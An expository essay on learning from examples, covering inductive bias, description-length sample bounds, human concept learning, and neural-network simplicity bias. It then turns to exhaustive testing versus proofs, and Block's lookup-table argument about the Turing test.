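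In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a machine-learning program can't go beyond its examples without a *bias*, his word for any reason to prefer one behaviour to another apart from agreement with the examples. He considered a program that keeps every behaviour consistent with its examples and decides new cases by majority vote among them. If the program starts with all possible behaviours, every vote on an unseen case is a tie, so it can only repeat its examples.

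One kind of bias is a restricted language, such as one that can describe only weighted votes. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a program can't learn a behaviour its language can't describe, however many examples it gets. For example, a program limited to weighted votes will never learn "exactly one of the two conditions holds". Utgoff and Mitchell suggested a way for a program to extend its own language when this happens. But a richer language allows more behaviours, so the program needs more examples to choose among them.

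*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses two theorems about the limits of learning from examples. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learner has an average accuracy of 50 per cent on unseen examples when all yes/no problems count equally. A learner that expects each new case to have the same answer as the most similar old one does no better on this average than a learner that expects the opposite answer. A later theorem, which makes no assumption about how common each problem is, shows that for every learner there is a problem on which it will probably do badly, although some other learner gets every case right.

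### Why the average over all problems misleads

Goldblum and colleagues accept both theorems but think they have little bearing on practice. Real problems are compressible, but an average over all problems gives nearly all its weight to incompressible ones.

A trained neural network can be used to compress data. Suppose a reader has 50,000 pictures from ten equally common classes and needs to know the class of each. Listing the class of every picture takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for every picture, the list shrinks to 50,000 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 7,600 bits. The reader also needs the network, so this method saves space only if the network takes up less than about 158,000 bits.

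Goldblum and colleagues therefore compressed the networks too. The total length, including the networks, was still well below that of the plain list of labels for two standard image collections and for most of the data tables they tried. By the counting argument, random labels have less than one chance in 2^99 of becoming 100 bits shorter, so these labels were almost certainly not drawn at random from all possible labels.

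The same preference for short descriptions seems to help across unrelated subjects. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Although the data had no spatial arrangement, the networks learned well enough for a mathematical guarantee to account for most of their accuracy. GPT-3, an early large language model, was exponentially more likely to produce number sequences with short formulas than those with long ones, and untrained language models had the same bias.

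This is strong evidence that the data people work with are far from typical of all possible data. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because people mostly collect data where they expect a pattern. The reply also rests on the assumption that patterns found so far will continue, which David Hume questioned in 1748.

### How many examples are enough

If a behaviour has a short description, a learner can learn it approximately from fairly few examples. Suppose the description takes L bits in a language fixed in advance, so that there are at most 2^L candidates. The examples are drawn at random from the situations the learner will later face. A candidate is "bad" if it gives the wrong output in more than a fraction ε of those situations.

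1. A bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most 2^L bad candidates, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with every example is below 2^L · e^(−εm).
3. To keep this probability down to δ, it is enough to have

m = (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples.

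Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that still fits is right in at least a fraction 1 − ε of situations. Leslie Valiant founded a theory of learning on guarantees of this kind in 1984.

The table below applies the formula to the earlier restrictions on a device with twenty conditions, allowing an error rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure.

| What we know in advance | Bits | Random examples |
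|---|---|---|
| Only three conditions matter | 19 | 1,617 |
| Only the number of "yes" conditions matters | 21 | 1,756 |
| The conditions settle the output in order of priority | 102 | 7,370 |
| The output is a weighted vote against a threshold | 340 | 23,867 |
| Nothing | 1,048,576 | 72.7 million |

The formula is useless in the last case because the complete table has only about a million rows. To be right on 99 per cent of all the rows, a learner who knows nothing in advance has to see about 98 per cent of them and guess the rest.

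The number of conditions affects how many examples are needed only through L. If three conditions out of a thousand determine the output, L is 36 and 2,795 examples are enough, although the table would have 2^1000 rows.

The formula requires a candidate that fits every example. Goldblum and colleagues use a version that allows some misfits and doesn't require the learner to know L beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on the m examples by at most

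√((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

where K is the length of the description that the learner settles on, in a language whose descriptions mark their own ends. For a 19-bit description, bringing this margin down to one percentage point takes 80,828 examples, fifty times as many as before. For a network that compresses to 20,000 bits, 50,000 examples give a margin of 37 percentage points. Real networks often do much better than such guarantees.

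All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples. If we learn the fan's behaviour only in winter, when the window is nearly always shut, we may be wrong about most summer days. Even if the source stays the same, the remaining errors may all fall in one rare but important situation. Random examples are also inefficient for getting every row right. To guarantee an error rate below one row in a million, the learner would need about 17 million random examples, many times the number of rows.

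### What people find hard to learn

The formula gives a reason to prefer short descriptions, and people seem to prefer them too. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman measured how hard people find different yes/no rules to learn and compared this with the length of the shortest "and", "or" and "not" formula for each rule, counting every mention of a condition.

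Feldman started from a 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. They used three conditions and rules that are true in exactly four of the eight rows. There are only six such rules if those that differ only by swapping or reversing conditions are counted as the same.

| Type | Example | Length according to Feldman | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | a | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b, or neither | 4 | 4 |
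| III | b if c holds, otherwise a | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at least two of a, b and c | 6 | 5 |
| V | a exactly when b and c both hold | 6 | 6 |
| VI | an odd number of a, b and c | 10 | 10 |

People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III to V, which were about equally hard, and type VI hardest. Feldman's lengths match this order exactly. The bathroom fan's rule is type IV.

Feldman then tested 41 types of rule with three or four conditions. Participants saw drawings of "amoebas" that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. For a limited time, the screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members of an invented species. Participants then saw the amoebas one by one and sorted them from memory. The rules fell into six groups, with 20 to 57 participants for each.

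Accuracy fell as the shortest formula got longer. It was also higher when the smaller set of amoebas was labelled as the species. Feldman used this second effect to explain an old finding that people learn "a and b" more easily than "a or b". The two rules have equally long formulas and both separate one row from the other three, but only "and" makes that row the positive one.

Formula length and labelling together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. After Feldman averaged over the two labellings, length explained between 37 and 98 per cent of the variation within a group, depending on which of the six groups it was. Two of the groups contained only three types of rule each, so a close fit in those groups means little.

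Later work weakened the exact match between formula length and the 1961 results. Feldman had shortened his formulas with approximate methods, and Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that some could be shorter. Type III can be written as "(b and c) or (a and not c)", which has four mentions of variables, and type IV as "(a and b) or (c and (a or b))", which has five. With the correct lengths, types II and III have equally long formulas, although people find type II easier. The formulas for types III to V differ in length, although people find these types about equally hard.

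The length of a rule also depends on the language used to write it. If "exactly one of" counted as a basic word alongside "and" and "or", type VI would need only three mentions, the same number as "all three hold". Since people find type VI so hard, either their mental language has no such word or something other than length makes the rule difficult.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important but noted its restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept. Many everyday categories, such as furniture, have no clear defining rule. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), including Feldman, replaced the single shortest formula with a probability for every possible rule. Longer rules start with lower probabilities, and examples then raise or lower each rule's probability. Their learner can also treat a few examples as exceptions,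 so it can keep a simple rule despite one awkward case.

### Simple behaviours in neural networks

Neural networks tend to produce simple behaviours, even though nobody programs them to look for short formulas. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes experiments by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who filled untrained networks with random numbers and recorded which yes/no behaviour each network computed. Simple behaviours came up far more often than complicated ones.

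A weighted vote with random weights produces some behaviours much more often than others. Suppose there are three conditions, each with an independent weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the output is 1 when the weights of the conditions that hold add up to more than zero. All three weights are negative one time in eight, and then the output is always 0. If all 256 possible behaviours were equally likely, this one would come up only one time in 256.

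The preference for simple behaviours has to be strong to make a difference. The number of possible descriptions doubles with every extra bit of length, so complicated behaviours will dominate by number unless each extra bit also cuts a behaviour's probability by roughly half or more. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several lines of evidence on yes/no behaviours and concludes that deep networks have an exponential preference of this kind.

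That preference depends on how the network is set up. If the random weights are very large, each layer magnifies tiny differences between inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* proves that every behaviour is equally likely in the fully chaotic limit. Like Mitchell's unbiased program, such a network could fit its examples, but its predictions for other rows would be no better than guesses.

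A preference for simplicity can also mislead. Harshay Shah and colleagues warned in 2020 that networks may rely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer and ignore others that are more reliable. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* accepts that this may be a problem but treats it as secondary to the question of why networks can generalise at all. The random networks are good evidence about what a network tends to compute before training, but less direct evidence about what training finds, since the training method could add its own preferences.

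### Why a short description can be hard to find

A short description that fits enough examples will probably be right, but the learner still has to find one. The cipher in the earlier example has a 128-bit key. According to the formula, 9,172 random examples of one output bit are enough to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that any key that fits them all predicts that bit correctly in at least 99 per cent of cases. But trying all 2^128 keys would take far too long, and no faster method is known for a good cipher.

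Some other behaviours with equally short descriptions are easy to find. Suppose there are twenty switches, and a light is on when an odd number of the switches in an unknown selection are on. There are 2^20 possible selections, so a description takes 20 bits. Each observation gives one equation for whether the number of selected switches that are on is odd or even. About 22 random observations are usually enough to identify the selection, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly with the elimination method taught in school algebra.

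Finding the shortest description can be hard even with the complete table. For general programs it is impossible in principle, as Chaitin's argument showed. For formulas it is possible but, as Feldman notes, computationally intractable, so he had to use approximate methods. William Masek proved in 1979 that finding the shortest list of cases for a given table is NP-hard.

A similar problem is to find the smallest circuit for a table in which some rows may hold any output. In 2020 Rahul Ilango showed that this takes more than polynomial time if the exponential time hypothesis is true. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so his argument no longer supports the conclusion. However, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022, without the hypothesis, that the problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions. A polynomial-time method that solves it in every case would therefore give a polynomial-time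 method, using random choices, for every problem in NP.

Learners rarely need the shortest description. According to the formula, one that is twice as long requires roughly twice as many examples. The extra examples are a small burden compared with searching through all circuits. There are about 2^220 circuits with 19 gates and twenty conditions, including the one that computes parity.

### Checking beliefs row by row

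Checking something that already exists, such as a set of beliefs or a machine, may also involve an exponential number of rows. A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them are true in at least one row of its truth table, so the obvious test is to go through the rows looking for one.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. He calculated that it could not finish the table for 138 independent propositions in twenty billion years, then a common estimate of the age of the universe. The figure is right. If a proton is 10^−15 metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10^−24 seconds, so 137 propositions take about 18 billion years and 138 take about 37 billion. With modern values for the proton's size and the age of the universe, the number falls only to 136.

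The calculation rules out only this method of checking consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, checking a finite set of beliefs for consistency is the standard NP-complete problem. A method that is fast in every case is therefore unlikely to exist, but programs for this problem routinely handle formulas that have thousands of variables and enough structure.

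Checking beliefs is harder in more expressive logics. When beliefs can be about what several other people know, checking them is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. No general method can check beliefs that use "all" and "some" freely.

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes how people manage without checking all their beliefs. They can think about only a handful of items at once, and the rest of their beliefs stay inactive in long-term memory. Searching all of that memory would take too long, so they search only the part that seems relevant. This works if related beliefs are stored together.

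Dividing 140 propositions into fourteen groups of ten, each with its own truth table, reduces the total number of rows from 2^140 to 14 × 1,024 = 14,336. However, checking each table separately does not detect contradictions between beliefs in different groups.

Cherniak gives the example of Smith, who knows that a flame can ignite petrol but holds a lighted match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith thinks of the match as a source of light instead of a source of ignition. In a real case, microbiologists knew for at least a decade before the discovery of penicillin that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures. They also knew that a clear spot means the bacteria aren't growing, but they treated the moulds as a laboratory nuisance and didn't connect the two facts.

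Cherniak concludes that no workable memory can avoid such lapses entirely. If the groups are too large, each search takes too long, and if they are too small, too many connections go unnoticed. His argument shows that a mind with human limits must divide its beliefs somehow, but he doesn't claim that people divide them in the best way.

### Testing machines

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used a multiplier to make the same point about machines. The complete table for multiplying two 27-bit numbers has 2^54 rows, or about 1.8 × 10^16. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than ten thousand years (about 11,400 years at 20 microseconds each).

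A processor that does a billion multiplications a second could go through Dijkstra's table in about 208 days. His argument still holds for the 64-bit numbers that computers now use, because their table has 2^128 rows and would take about 10^19 years to check even at a trillion tests a second.

Random tests can still show that failures are rare. A single finished device is the only candidate, so L is zero in the sample formula and ln(1/δ)/ε tests are enough. If 300 random tests all succeed, we can be 95 per cent confident that the device fails in fewer than 1 per cent of situations, however many conditions it has. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, we would need about three billion tests without a failure.

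Testers can do better if they know something about how faults arise. In 2004, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo published data on how many conditions had to combine to trigger each known fault in several kinds of software. For example, a fault that appears only when a certain font is selected and the printer is offline needs two conditions.

| Software | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Four or fewer | Six or fewer |
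|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

No fault in these data needed more than six conditions to trigger it. If that holds for a new program, testers can use a *covering array* instead of trying every row. This is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any six conditions occurs at least once.

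These sets of tests stay small because each test covers many combinations at once. Thirty yes/no conditions form 435 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 1,740 combinations in total. Each test covers one combination for every pair, and eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 1,740.

We can estimate how many tests larger groups need by choosing tests at random. A random test includes a given combination of t values with probability 2^−t, so m tests all miss it with probability (1 − 2^−t)^m. There are C(30,t)·2^t combinations to cover. Once m is large enough that the expected number of missed combinations is below one, some set of m tests must cover them all.

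| Size of group | Combinations to cover | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,740 | 26 |
| 3 | 32,480 | 78 |
| 4 | 438,480 | 202 |
| 5 | 4,560,192 | 483 |
| 6 | 38,001,600 | 1,109 |

The complete table has over a billion rows. A thirty-first condition would double the number of rows but raise the last number in the table only from 1,109 to 1,122. The number of tests grows exponentially with the size of the group, as the description length did when only a few conditions mattered.

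The evidence for stopping at six comes from faults that somebody noticed. A fault that needs twelve conditions might go unnoticed for years, so the true share of complicated faults could be higher than the data suggest. A covering array is also poor protection against sabotage. If someone builds in a malfunction that occurs in only one of the billion rows, 1,109 tests have about one chance in a million of finding it. The testers also have to know the correct output for every test, and for some programs working that out is the hardest part of testing.

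### Proofs that cover every row

Dijkstra's own conclusion was that we have to use the structure of a machine to convince ourselves that it is correct. Addition is a simple example. When we add two binary numbers by hand, each position combines two digits and a carry from the position to its right, and produces a digit of the sum and a new carry. That step has three yes/no inputs, so we can check it completely in eight rows. (Its rule for the carry, "at least two of three", is the bathroom fan's rule with a sensor for a shut window.)

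Once the eight rows for a single position have been checked, a short argument shows that the adder is correct for numbers of any length. No carry comes into the rightmost position, so the first step starts correctly. If the carry into a position is correct, the digit and the carry out of it are also correct, so every position is correct. This replaces checking all 2^54 rows of the table for an adder of 27-bit numbers. Long multiplication is a series of additions, so the same approach works for Dijkstra's multiplier.

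Such a proof relies on access to the mechanism. An inspector who can only feed inputs into a sealed box can't prove anything about the untested rows, because a different mechanism could have given the same outputs so far.

The length of a proof also depends on the rules of reasoning it may use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, by which at least two of eleven pigeons in ten holes must share a hole. With a yes/no variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, the formula has 110 variables and its truth table has 2^110 rows. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in *resolution*, a simple system that many automatic provers rely on, even the shortest proofs of the principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Two years later, Samuel Buss found proofs of polynomial length in a standard textbook system.

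Probably no proof system has short proofs for every behaviour. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of all the formulas that are true in every row exists only if NP equals coNP. The class coNP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a justification for the answer "no". Most researchers believe the two classes are different, in which case short proofs can replace enumeration for many behaviours but not for all.

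The main obstacle to proving real software correct has mostly been labour. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's memory and processor. In 2009, after about twenty person-years of work on the proof, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly nine thousand lines of code meet the specification for every input. The original proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates source code for the processor, worked correctly, and it could not show that the specification was what users wanted.

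AI systems have begun to take over this work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first. These proofs cover much less than the seL4 proof. One shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size, which covers an enormous number of rows but only one kind of failure.

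Trained neural networks are harder to prove things about because nobody designed their mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method that starts from a researcher's explanation of how a network works. A program uses the explanation and the network's parameters to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should let the program guarantee a high accuracy with little computation.

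Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), tried this on small networks trained to pick out the largest of K numbers. If each number is an integer from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four. A brute-force proof runs the network on every list and gives its exact accuracy. For lists of ten numbers there are about 10^18 inputs, too many for brute force to be practical.

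The shorter proofs use the fact that these networks give most weight to the largest number in the list and then copy it to the output. This lets a program check lists in groups, by calculating how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst case. If the network would still give the right answer, the whole group counts as correct, and otherwise it counts as wrong. A proof that only needs to distinguish lists by three of their numbers has at most 64^3, or 262,144, groups, even if the lists become longer.

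Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Proofs that used more of what they had learned about the network's mechanism needed less computation, and more faithful explanations of the network gave bounds closer to its true accuracy. But a shortcut that ignores small details of the network usually lowers the bound, because the proof has to assume that every ignored detail reduces accuracy as much as it could.

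The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found was that the small errors a proof ignores can add up. Suppose there are twenty such errors, each of which could shift the result by one unit up or down. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically between four and five units. A proof that covers every row has to allow for all twenty pointing the same way, which gives a total of twenty units. In a larger network, with many more such errors, the guarantee could easily become worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which would give up the certainty about every row that distinguishes a proof from a test.

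Their networks had a single layer and lacked some components of ordinary language models. The researchers also could not greatly shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying the chosen number to the output. The experiment shows that understanding a mechanism can replace much of the enumeration in a very small network, but the method is still far from working on the networks people actually use.

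## What the size of a description shows about the mechanism behind a behaviour

Two devices with the same table can work in different ways, so behaviour alone never reveals a mechanism. If we also know how much a device can store, we can sometimes rule a mechanism out. A device that can store much less than its full table can't be looking up its answers there. Philosophers arrived at this argument while debating whether a machine that talks sensibly must be intelligent.

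### Block's table of conversations

In 1950, Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass by looking up every reply.

Its programmers write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge could say at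 each point. This version is a complete table with a row for every possible sequence of the judge's messages.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant games are not evidence of his own skill.

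Block concludes that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces the behaviour. This view, which he calls psychologism, allows many kinds of intelligent mechanism, including ones very unlike ours, and excludes only some, such as the table. He extends the argument from conversation to everything a person does, since a robot could round off its sensor readings finely enough to make no difference and still have only finitely many inputs. Philosophers often call Block's machine Blockhead, a name Chapman also gave his block-stacking program.

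McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated the number of rows. If each message can have up to 500 characters, there are about 7 × 10^988 possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. He therefore allows only messages of up to 85 words from the 10,000 most common ones, with a few extra characters for new words and punctuation. That leaves about 3.3 × 10^367. For an hour with fifty exchanges, the table then has about 10^18,376 rows. (McDermott's own total is 10^17,500, which is lower than his other figures imply.)

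The machine needs only about 61,000 bits of memory, less than 8 kilobytes, to keep its place in the conversation, because that is enough to number all the rows. Nearly all of its size comes from the stored replies.

Simple programming tricks would make the machine smaller. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, the table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A program that stores the name and repeats it needs only one branch. Schoppers used variables to get the same saving. But McDermott insists that the argument is about a complete table. Nobody has found a short list of tricks that would make the table small enough to store and still let it pass the test. A program with enough of these tricks would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

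### How long a conversation a table could cover

Shieber (2007) asks in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* how much of such a table the universe could hold. He assumes that every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, the scale at which known physics breaks down, can store one bit. That gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre and at most 10^184 bits in the part of the universe that could affect us, which he rounds up to 10^200.

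Ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, because the earlier text makes most characters easy to guess, so there are about 2^n typical texts of n characters. For 664 characters, that is about 10^200 texts, and a table with even one bit for each would fill Shieber's universe. A text of that length takes about 40 seconds to say at 200 words a minute.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, added that a signal has to reach the stored reply in time, so a memory billions of light years across would be useless. This constraint reduces the longest possible conversation to about 27 seconds. He also calculated the longest conversation possible with a ball of memory one mile in radius that holds a terabit in every cubic centimetre.

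| Memory | Bits | Characters | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball one mile in radius | about 2 × 10^28 | 94 | 5.6 seconds |
| Universe, limited by surface area | 10^120 | 399 | 24 seconds |
| Universe, one bit per smallest cube, rounded up | 10^200 | 664 | 40 seconds |
| A thousand more orders of magnitude | 10^1200 | 3,986 | 4 minutes |

Each doubling of the memory adds only one character to the conversation, so the result hardly depends on the details of the physics.

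Shieber counts about 3 × 10^150 typical texts of 500 characters, while McDermott's rules allow more than 10^367 messages of that length. A table of typical texts could fool a judge who writes ordinary English, but a judge who strings words together in odd ways would expose it sooner.

These limits matter only if the machine could also handle conversations that nobody has tried. If the judge's words were known in advance, the machine could store just that one conversation. Shieber therefore relies on sampling. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, the probability that it handles three quarters or more of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about one in 500 for a hundred conversations and about one in 10^27 for a thousand.

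Many real judges begin with "How are you?" rather than choosing at random from all typical conversations, so a machine can get further with stored answers than this calculation suggests. A judge who wants to expose a table should choose topics its builders couldn't have predicted.

### Whether a merely possible table is enough

Block knew that his table would be too large to build, but he was arguing against a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to be right in every possible case. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. Shieber accepts this part of the argument. He agrees that the machine is logically possible and that sensible conversation therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

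Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the table might fit into a human head. Shieber replies with the holographic principle, which says that the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. Physicists widely accept this principle but haven't proved it, and even if it is true, it doesn't show that such a table is logically impossible.

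A defender of behavioural definitions could say that a system is intelligent if it can converse sensibly without a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this size condition concerns what is inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. This seems right as a point about definitions.

Shieber replies that behaviour can still show whether a machine meets the condition. A single machine has a fixed size, so "exponential growth" doesn't clearly apply to it. He therefore asks whether the machine can handle conversations with more bits than the logarithm of its storage. If no machine can store more than 10^200 bits, a conversation of about a minute is long enough to test this. So even if Block is right about what intelligence is, we can rule out his table in practice. Shieber claims only that Block's table is no reason to doubt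 that a machine that passes the test is intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion for a different reason. It accepts that the machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to the machine's linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes.

### Levesque's two books for addition

Size also matters to another argument against Turing's test. The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a book of rules that told him how to write convincing replies in Chinese, a language he didn't understand. He concluded that the right behaviour doesn't require understanding. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* replaces Chinese with addition, because we can say exactly what a book for addition would contain.

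A person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to find their sum in a book. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and continues through all twenty numbers to the entry where the sum is printed. The book has 10^200 entries, so each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have to hold 10^120 of them. A book with only 10^20 of the entries could exist, but the chance that it covered a randomly chosen list would be one in 10^180.

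Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of digits, and a few procedures that use the table to add up a column of twenty digits, carry, and move on to the next column. Levesque argues that anyone who memorised Book B would have learned to add, perhaps without realising that the marks stood for numbers.

Levesque concludes that even behaviour this simple requires the appropriate mental qualities. The count supports only part of this conclusion. It rules out Book A, but a behaviour can have several short descriptions, and we still have to decide which of them involve the ability in question. For addition, most people would accept any short procedure that always gives the right sum.

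Conversation is harder to judge. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". It had about two hundred lines, far too few to be a table of conversations, yet Block rightly calls it completely unintelligent. It fooled some people for a short time, but not judges who set out to test it.

Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that any conversation that convinces us somebody is conscious is finite, and sets a generous limit of 10^20 bits. A table of all such conversations is therefore finite, and following it is computable. Someone who thinks that no computer could ever pass Turing's test must then claim that the program would have to be astronomically large or slow. Nobody has come close to proving such a limit, which is unsurprising given how little anyone can prove about the circuits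 needed for 3-SAT.

Aaronson also considers the reply to Searle that a compact program would need to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason to pass the Turing test. He finds the idea interesting, but it implies that a small program could be sentient while an enormous table with the same behaviour was not, because of their difference in size. He takes no position on this.

### A table made from a model of a mind

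McDermott questions whether Block's table would be as stupid as it seems. Block imagines people writing the replies, but a program could also produce them. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk like her, and will run for only an hour. Compilers sometimes speed up a program by *unrolling* a loop, which means writing out its steps several times instead of sending the program back to the start of the loop. McDermott proves that changes of this kind could turn the model into a tree of tests on the judge's messages, equivalent to Block's table.

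The machine for running parity illustrates this. For a run of twenty observations, we can write out twenty copies of its four-row table in sequence, then give every possible history its own copy of the later steps. This produces a tree, and the stored bit becomes unnecessary because the machine's position in the tree determines it. The result is the table of histories, which has over two million rows and the same outputs as the machine. This expansion reverses Bryant's method of merging identical remainders.

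Each change preserves the behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the model of Aunt Bertha would stop being intelligent. He argues that if the model has beliefs, the table does too.

The gradual change doesn't prove this, because many small steps can remove a property even if no single step does. The parity machine uses the same four rows at every step, while the final table uses each row at most once in a run, which is a real difference even though it appears gradually.

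Another difficulty for McDermott's argument is how the table gets its replies. To put a finished reply in each row, the compiler has to carry out the steps by which the model would have reached it, in effect running the model through every possible conversation. Any thinking then takes place before the judge arrives, as it does when Block's programmers write the table. McDermott dismisses a table written by actors because it would only transmit their mental states. If the compiler leaves the steps in the tree for later, the machine still computes its replies and isn't yet a lookup table.

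His argument does show that we can't tell from a table's size or contents who or what produced it, because actors and a compiler could produce identical tables.

### A lower limit on the length of a table

Shieber's limits apply to every machine. If we know the length of a particular program, we can often rule out that it uses a complete table while assuming far less about physics.

Suppose a lookup table must store a representation of every input and output, and answers by finding the input and printing the matching output. It may compress its entries, as long as it can decode each one separately. Let m be the total number of entries, half of them inputs and half outputs. If entry i occurs n_i times and its code takes l_i bits, the table takes Σ n_i·l_i bits.

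The codes can't all be short. To be separable without extra markers, they must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the different entries. Making one code a bit shorter doubles its share of this total and leaves less for the others. The shortest table uses the whole total, and calculus shows that 2^(−l_i) must then be proportional to n_i. Since the n_i add up to m, it follows that 2^(−l_i) = n_i/m, or l_i = log₂(m/n_i). The table therefore takes at least

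Σ n_i·log₂(m/n_i) = m·H bits,

where H is the entropy of an entry picked at random from the table. A program that is shorter than this and has answered all m/2 inputs correctly can't be a lookup table of this kind. (Code lengths must be whole numbers, so a real table may need slightly more.)

For example, suppose a sealed box contains a program of a million bits that seems to add a thousand 0s to the end of any string. We choose test strings so that no string occurs twice among the inputs and outputs, so H equals log₂ m. After 31,500 correct answers, a table would have 63,000 entries of at least 15.94 bits each, about 1,004,000 bits in total. That is more than the program contains, so the program isn't a lookup table. In practice a table would exceed a million bits after fewer answers, because the formula leaves out the program that searches the table and turns the short codes back into long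 strings.

A program that follows the rule stays the same length no matter how many strings we test, while the table grows with each new string. But the test doesn't prove that the tested program follows this rule, because it could be computing another function that agrees with the rule on all 31,500 strings.

### Tables that the definition misses

The limit depends heavily on the requirement that a table store its inputs. A table in a fixed order doesn't need to store them, as the bathroom fan's eight-bit string showed. Suppose a device has 15 yes/no conditions and a one-bit output that is 1 in half of the rows. According to the formula, a lookup table of its 32,768 rows takes at least 589,824 bits. In a fixed order, the same rows take 32,768 bits, an eighteenth as many. A 100,000-bit program containing only the output column and a routine for finding the right place in it could therefore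 pass every test and still not count as a lookup table.

We can also detect ordered tables by choosing inputs at random from a very large set. A hundred yes/no conditions give about 10^30 inputs, and a million-bit program can store at most a million one-bit outputs. A random input will almost certainly fall outside any such table, so the program has to rely on a default. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the default is right half the time, and the probability of twenty correct answers in a row is about one in a million. Twenty random tests are therefore stronger evidence than thousands of tests that the builder could have foreseen.

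Many programs combine a table with some calculation. To square the last digit of any whole number, a program can isolate that digit and look up its square in a table with ten rows. The program is correct for infinitely many inputs, although part of it is a table. Levesque's Book B also combines the two. Its ten-by-ten table could be replaced with one for pairs of two-digit numbers, which would have 10,000 entries and halve the number of columns to work through. A table for pairs of ten-digit numbers would have 10^20 entries. No natural point in this series of books separates adding from looking up.

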